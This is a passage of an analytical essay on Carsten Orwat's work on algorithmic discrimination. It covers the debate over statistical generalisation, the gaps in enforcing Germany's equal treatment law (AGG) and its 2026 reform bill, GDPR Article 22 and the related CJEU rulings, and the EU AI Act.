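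The risk that a company will exploit a structural advantage over its customers can grow as prediction improves. A company that can tell how much a customer depends on its product can charge more or offer worse terms. Orwat adds that customers of large platforms often cannot leave without losing their contacts or trading partners. He cites the Constitutional Court's 2018 decision on football stadium bans, which held that private parties may not use a monopoly or structural advantage to exclude people from such events without factual reasons. He acknowledges that it is still largely unclear when this principle would apply to algorithms.

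### The objection that all judgement generalises

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer and the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen question the contrast between generalising and judging individuals. If Svea Ekonomi had asked for a payslip, it would still have relied on the generalisation that people with steady incomes usually repay. Employers who use interviews or work samples also predict future behaviour from what has been true of other people. Schauer therefore argues that individual assessment replaces one generalisation with another, often a better one. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information one can reasonably obtain, which may include statistics about groups. *Differences that make a difference* likewise attributes the ethical problems of computational profiling to statistical discrimination in general, not to the use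 of computers.

Giving up accurate proxies also has drawbacks. Suppose the lender in the earlier example earns 1 unit from each repaid loan and loses 3 from each default, so that it breaks even at a default rate of 25%. With the finer model, it lends to 450 people who repay and 50 who do not, for a profit of 300. If a law banned this model and the lender went back to the coarser one, it would lose that profit, and 450 creditworthy people would lose their loans. If the law instead required the lender to lend to all 1,000 people, it would lose 200 and would probably try to recover the money from other customers.

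Orwat accepts that abandoning differentiation can be costly and notes, citing Britz, that individual assessment may itself invade privacy or stigmatise people. But he argues that some generalisations are easier to justify than others, depending on the severity of the consequences and the available alternatives. The same error rate may be tolerable in advertising and unacceptable in sentencing. A lender that could ask for proof of income at little cost has a weak justification for relying on mother tongue instead. Orwat reports that Schauer himself expects people to overuse proxies when the data are cheap, even where they could assess individuals with reasonable effort.

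It also matters who gains. Britz points out that a private company saves resources for itself and not for the general public. Suppose a lender refuses 500 people, and checking their income and spending would identify all 250 who are creditworthy. Lending to those 250 would earn the company 250 units, but at 0.6 units per check, checking all 500 would cost 300, so the lender will not do it. If the loan is also worth 0.5 units to each of the 250 borrowers, the total benefit is 375, which is more than the checks cost. The lender's decision ignores the borrowers' share of that benefit, which is what Orwat means by an externality.

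The strongest reason to treat a payslip differently from other proxies is that it gives the applicant a chance to be heard. A payslip also supports a generalisation, but the applicant can provide it, explain it and correct errors in it, whereas he can do little about the average behaviour of Finnish-speaking men. Orwat also draws on the legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, who allows generalisation but holds that treating people as individuals requires giving due weight to relevant, reasonably available evidence of how they have shaped their own lives. A record of paying one's bills is such evidence, while gender and mother tongue are not.

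Orwat does not tell lenders or legislatures how many creditworthy people a system may turn away. He thinks efficiency and fairness cannot be measured on a common scale and leaves the balance between them to politics and law. A hearing also lets the official who conducts it act on the prejudice that scoring was supposed to remove.

Judging people more individually usually requires more information about them, which adds to the profiles that threaten self-presentation. Orwat recognizes this dilemma and proposes that the people affected should control their data. But applicants who do will tend to share what helps them, and a lender may then use missing information as another proxy, treating it as a bad sign.

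## Testing whether anti-discrimination law reaches the harm

The prohibitions in Germany's AGG apply whether a person or a program makes the decision, and Orwat sees no need for a further general ban in labour and civil law. He criticises the obstacles a victim may face under the existing law. The characteristic behind the treatment may not be protected, the company may have an excuse the law accepts, the victim may be unable to notice or prove the treatment, and there may be nobody else with the right to sue.

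Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh (2023), lawyers advising the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, later reached a similar view. In *Coded Bias*, they consider weak enforcement of the AGG the greatest obstacle to protection against discriminatory algorithms. They write that enforcement was already weak before the technology arrived, but that opaque systems make the problem worse.

The federal government has since proposed a reform, the *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2026), which it sent to parliament at the end of May 2026. The bill mainly implements European law, including two 2024 directives on standards for equality bodies, the public agencies that support victims of discrimination. Germany had to implement these directives by 19 June 2026. According to von Stosch's *Der lange Weg zu einem wirksamen Diskriminierungsschutz*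 (2026), parliament gave the bill a first reading in June and its legal affairs committee held a hearing on 5 October. At the end of October, more than four months after the deadline, the bill was still a draft.

### Protected characteristics and covered contracts

Software can infer characteristics that the AGG does not list. Orwat mentions mood, naivety, suggestibility, depression, social status and character. Suppose a shop charges a customer more because its software rates them as gullible. That customer has no claim under the AGG unless the rating also puts a protected group, such as older people, at a particular disadvantage. The AGG's list also omits political opinion, health and biometric features, which are sensitive data under the GDPR. However, a long-term illness may count as a disability under the AGG.

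Orwat recommends reviewing the list of protected characteristics. He is most concerned about inferences about how much someone depends on a product or a job, because a company could exploit this. But he concedes that little is known about how organisations use such systems, and he asks for research first. Adding characteristics might also create rights that are even harder to use than the existing ones, a difficulty he does not discuss. People usually know their own age and gender, but they rarely know that software has rated them as naive.

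Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh propose adding only "relationships" to the list of protected characteristics. They put more weight on rewriting the AGG's definitions so that they clearly cover discrimination that results from attributing group characteristics to individuals. The Bundesregierung's bill adds no characteristic and changes only one word in the list, replacing the German word for age with a more precise one.

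Outside employment, the AGG's ban on discrimination by age, religion, disability or sexual orientation applies mainly to mass transactions, which a company typically makes with many people on comparable terms. The agency asked Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh to examine what happens when software tailors every offer, so that comparable terms may no longer exist. A company that differentiates more finely could then more easily argue that the ban does not apply.

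The bill would remove the restriction to mass transactions for gender, which the European Commission has objected to since 2015. The AGG already protects people more widely against discrimination by ethnic origin. For gender, the new rule would still apply only if the company concludes such contracts without regard to the person, and a company that personalises its offers might deny that it does. The restriction would stay for the other characteristics.

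### What counts as an objective ground

Even a company that openly uses a protected characteristic may have a defence. In contracts for goods and services, the AGG permits different treatment by characteristics such as age or gender, but not ethnic origin, if there is an "objective ground". The law's examples include preventing danger, protecting privacy (as with separate sauna hours for men and women) and giving some people an advantage where nobody has an interest in enforcing equal treatment, such as a student discount.

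Lawyers disagree about whether a financial risk also counts as an objective ground. If it does, a lender could defend using age by pointing to expected defaults. Orwat cites commentators who would allow only a few such exceptions, but he also reports that credit scoring in online trade already uses protected characteristics, with economic interests treated as an objective ground.

Insurers have a clearer exception. They may set terms by religion, disability, age or sexual orientation if they follow "recognised principles of risk-adequate calculation", in particular by using relevant and accurate statistics. An insurer can therefore justify a higher premium for older customers by showing that its figures are correct. An unusually healthy 75-year-old still pays the same premium as an average one. Some of the lawyers Orwat cites want to restrict the exception, and one, Dagmar Schiek, rejects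 extending it to banks.

Orwat adds that the standard is becoming harder to apply. Experts may disagree about which of the many machine-learning methods suits a task, how accurate it must be and how to measure its errors, so it may no longer make sense to speak of a generally recognised method. He wants binding rules on permitted methods, characteristics, purposes and fields of use. Such rules would also help developers, who may now have to wait for a court to decide which variables they can use. The bill does not change these exceptions.

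Companies also have to justify criteria that only look neutral. Orwat cites the employment lawyers Dzida and Groh, who think employers will struggle to do so. Even if scientific studies show that a hiring system predicts performance, the employer may be unable to show that no equally suitable and less harmful method was available.

### Noticing and proving discrimination

The company has to defend itself only if someone brings a case. Danish officials told Orwat about job advertisements that Facebook had not shown to everyone. The people affected could not complain, because they did not know the advertisements existed. The Danish equality body learned of the case only because other people had seen the advertisements and reported them.

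Section 22 of the AGG makes discrimination easier to prove for people who do notice it. According to the commentary Orwat follows, a claimant must prove that they were treated differently from others and that they differ from them in a protected characteristic. They must also produce evidence that makes it substantially probable that the characteristic was the cause. The company then has to prove that it did not break the law.

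In the Svea Ekonomi case, the score openly used gender and language, so the link between those traits and the decision was easy to show. But an applicant rejected by a model that uses many proxies for such traits usually knows only the result. Offers may also differ between applicants and change from day to day.

Applicants would learn little about whether a lender discriminates by comparing their results with a few friends. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another. Among 20 applicants from each group, this would typically mean 12 and 9 approvals. If the lender treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap of three or more about four times in ten. Among 200 from each group, there would typically be 120 and 90 approvals, and chance would produce a gap of 30 or more only about three times in a thousand. Even then, the lender could reply that the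 groups differed in income or debts.

Researchers can collect enough cases without seeing a system's code. Orwat describes algorithm audits that send repeated automated queries to a website, create fictitious users who differ in one respect, or collect data from paid volunteers. These audits produced some of the best evidence in his collection. But they require money and statistical skill, and they don't work where outsiders cannot observe the results, as in closed administrative procedures or offers made to one customer at a time. They also may not show whether the data, the algorithm or the staff caused a difference in results.

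Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein are more optimistic, arguing in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. A manager may hide a motive or be unaware of it, and nobody can repeat a past job interview with a different applicant, but an investigator can rerun an algorithm with different inputs and examine which target and training data its developers chose. Kleinberg and colleagues say this holds only if the law makes organisations keep the relevant data and code and open them to examination.

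This condition removes most of the apparent conflict with Orwat. He describes an applicant who has no access, while they describe what an investigator with access could do. Some cases would still be difficult even with access. If the model used only proxies for gender, changing the entry for gender and running the model again would reveal nothing. The investigator would also have to compare results for real men and women, which requires knowing each person's gender.

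### Who may sue

Under the AGG, only victims can claim compensation. Orwat considers this poorly suited to systems that may treat thousands of people the same way. Suppose a pricing system overcharges 20,000 women by 50 euros each. The total damage is a million euros, but few of the women would risk legal costs to recover 50 euros. Job applicants may also decide not to claim because they still hope to work for the company or in the same industry.

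Orwat therefore wants associations to have a right of collective action. This would spread the cost of a case, but someone would still have to discover the discrimination. He also proposes that equality bodies and researchers test systems regularly, without waiting for a complaint.

The German agency is poorly equipped for this. It can commission studies, advise victims and publish recommendations, but in 2019 it could not sue, conduct its own investigations or demand documents. Orwat says that equality bodies or associations can sue in Belgium, Romania and the United Kingdom. Czech officials told him about a case of discriminatory insurance rates that they could assess only with the insurers' statistics, which they obtained because Czech law obliges companies to provide data on request.

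Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh agree with him on both points. They recommend giving the agency comprehensive rights to information and investigation and a right to sue, and allowing associations to pursue claims on victims' behalf. They also propose extending the AGG to the developers and service providers behind a system. Many companies may have built, adapted or supplied parts of it, and each can often show that it was not responsible. Orwat only suggests discussing whether to shift duties to developers.

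The German government's bill takes up one of their proposals, an independent conciliation service at the agency. Anyone who believes a company has violated their rights under the AGG could use it for free. The conciliator could ask the company for documents, and Section 22 would apply. This would narrow the access gap a little, but the bill sets no penalty for a company that refuses to provide them, and the conciliator's proposal would not be binding. Someone who has not noticed the discrimination would have no reason to apply.

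The agency could also assist victims at court hearings or, if a court asks, give an opinion on legal questions of fundamental importance, but it could not do both in the same case. According to the family ministry's (BMBFSFJ) *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes FAQ* (2026), the agency would have no right to sue, and associations would gain no new rights because the ministries could not agree on letting them pursue victims' claims.

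Victims would have four months to assert a claim instead of two. The BMBFSFJ admits that two months are often too short even to get an appointment for legal advice. Stein (2026) argues in *Diskriminierungsschutz im Arbeitsverhältnis ist eine Machtfrage* that the extension does not address the main problem. That criticism is particularly apt for algorithms, because two more months help someone who already suspects discrimination but do not provide the comparison with other applicants that a claim depends on.

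### Why data protection law does not close the gap

Data protection law could help in principle, because it requires companies to tell people what they do with personal data. But the purpose that a privacy policy must state reveals little about how a later decision might disadvantage someone. Orwat doubts that people can judge such consequences when they consent. Years may pass before a company uses the data for a decision, and by then the data may be with another company.

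Article 22 of the GDPR is more specific. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Orwat calls it one of the most important protections against algorithmic discrimination, but he finds several ways around it:

- Article 22 does not apply if a person has real power over the decision and regularly uses it. A company can therefore avoid the rule while its staff still rely heavily on scores.
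- A fully automated decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract, if a law permits it or if the person has explicitly consented.
- Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin, though not to age or gender, and explicit consent can satisfy these too.

Consent under the GDPR does not make discrimination lawful, because nobody can waive the AGG's protection. But the victim still has to bring a claim under the AGG, and discrimination is difficult to prove.

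When a contract or consent permits an automated decision, the company must at least let the person demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result. Orwat reports that some lawyers would grant human intervention only in justified individual cases. The person must also know that the decision was automated and why it might be wrong. Companies have to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", but lawyers disagreed in 2019 about how much this covers. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice gave priority to business secrets when it refused to make SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency, disclose its scoring formula.

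The Court of Justice of the European Union has since narrowed two of these gaps. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21), it held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding about a contract. A credit agency can therefore no longer avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to the lender.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. If the company invokes trade secrets, it has to submit the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The ruling makes the 2014 refusal hard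 to repeat in the same form.

Both rulings help people who already know that a score has harmed them. An explanation of their own score does not show them how the system treats other groups, and the exceptions for contracts and consent remain.

### Documentation, hearings and rules scaled to risk

Orwat would require organisations to document systems that use artificial intelligence or are particularly prone to discrimination, so that a court can reconstruct how a decision was made. Equality bodies should have access to these records when they suspect discrimination, under legal rules that also protect business secrets. He suggests building on the GDPR's data protection impact assessment, in which an organisation examines a system's risks before using it, by requiring the assessment to cover discrimination. Public authorities should also have to consult the equality body before they buy or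 use a risky system.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes similar duties on providers of high-risk systems, which include those for selecting job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. Providers must examine training data for possible biases, write technical documentation and build systems that record events automatically. The Act also lets public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law request this documentation, if their government has designated them. This meets part of Orwat's demand and part of a recommendation by Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh, who wanted the agency included in the Act. They also criticised the draft for lacking rules that ease the burden of proof. The final Act added none for victims of discrimination, who still depend on Section 22 of the AGG.

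Records help mainly after a decision, but Orwat also wants people to have a say beforehand. When a decision would affect someone's personal development, the organisation should first explain its criteria and let the person correct, supplement or challenge them. He derives this requirement from the right to self-presentation. Being able to contest a finished decision does not satisfy that right, because it leaves the burden on the person already harmed.

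Orwat suggests two ways to hold such a hearing without an official. Software could collect people's own accounts, or companies could publish clear categories of customers and let people choose the one that fits them. This would keep some of the savings from automation. But people would have an incentive to choose the category with the best terms, so a lender would still need to check some of the answers.

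Orwat would make the rules stricter where the risk is greater, taking account of the threat to dignity, the danger of injustice by generalisation and people's ability to protect themselves. Detailed rules on criteria and methods may be enough for some decisions, while others may need a ban. He cites San Francisco's 2019 ban on the city's use of facial recognition as an example.

In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Orwat and four colleagues examine how difficult it is to put such a scheme into practice. They argue that risks to fundamental rights are hard to measure because people disagree about what concepts such as dignity and fairness require. Someone has to choose a definition, decide how to weigh conflicting values and set an acceptable level of risk. The AI Act leaves many of these choices to companies and technical standards bodies. Orwat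 and his colleagues doubt that choices made this way have enough democratic legitimacy, and they call for further political debate.
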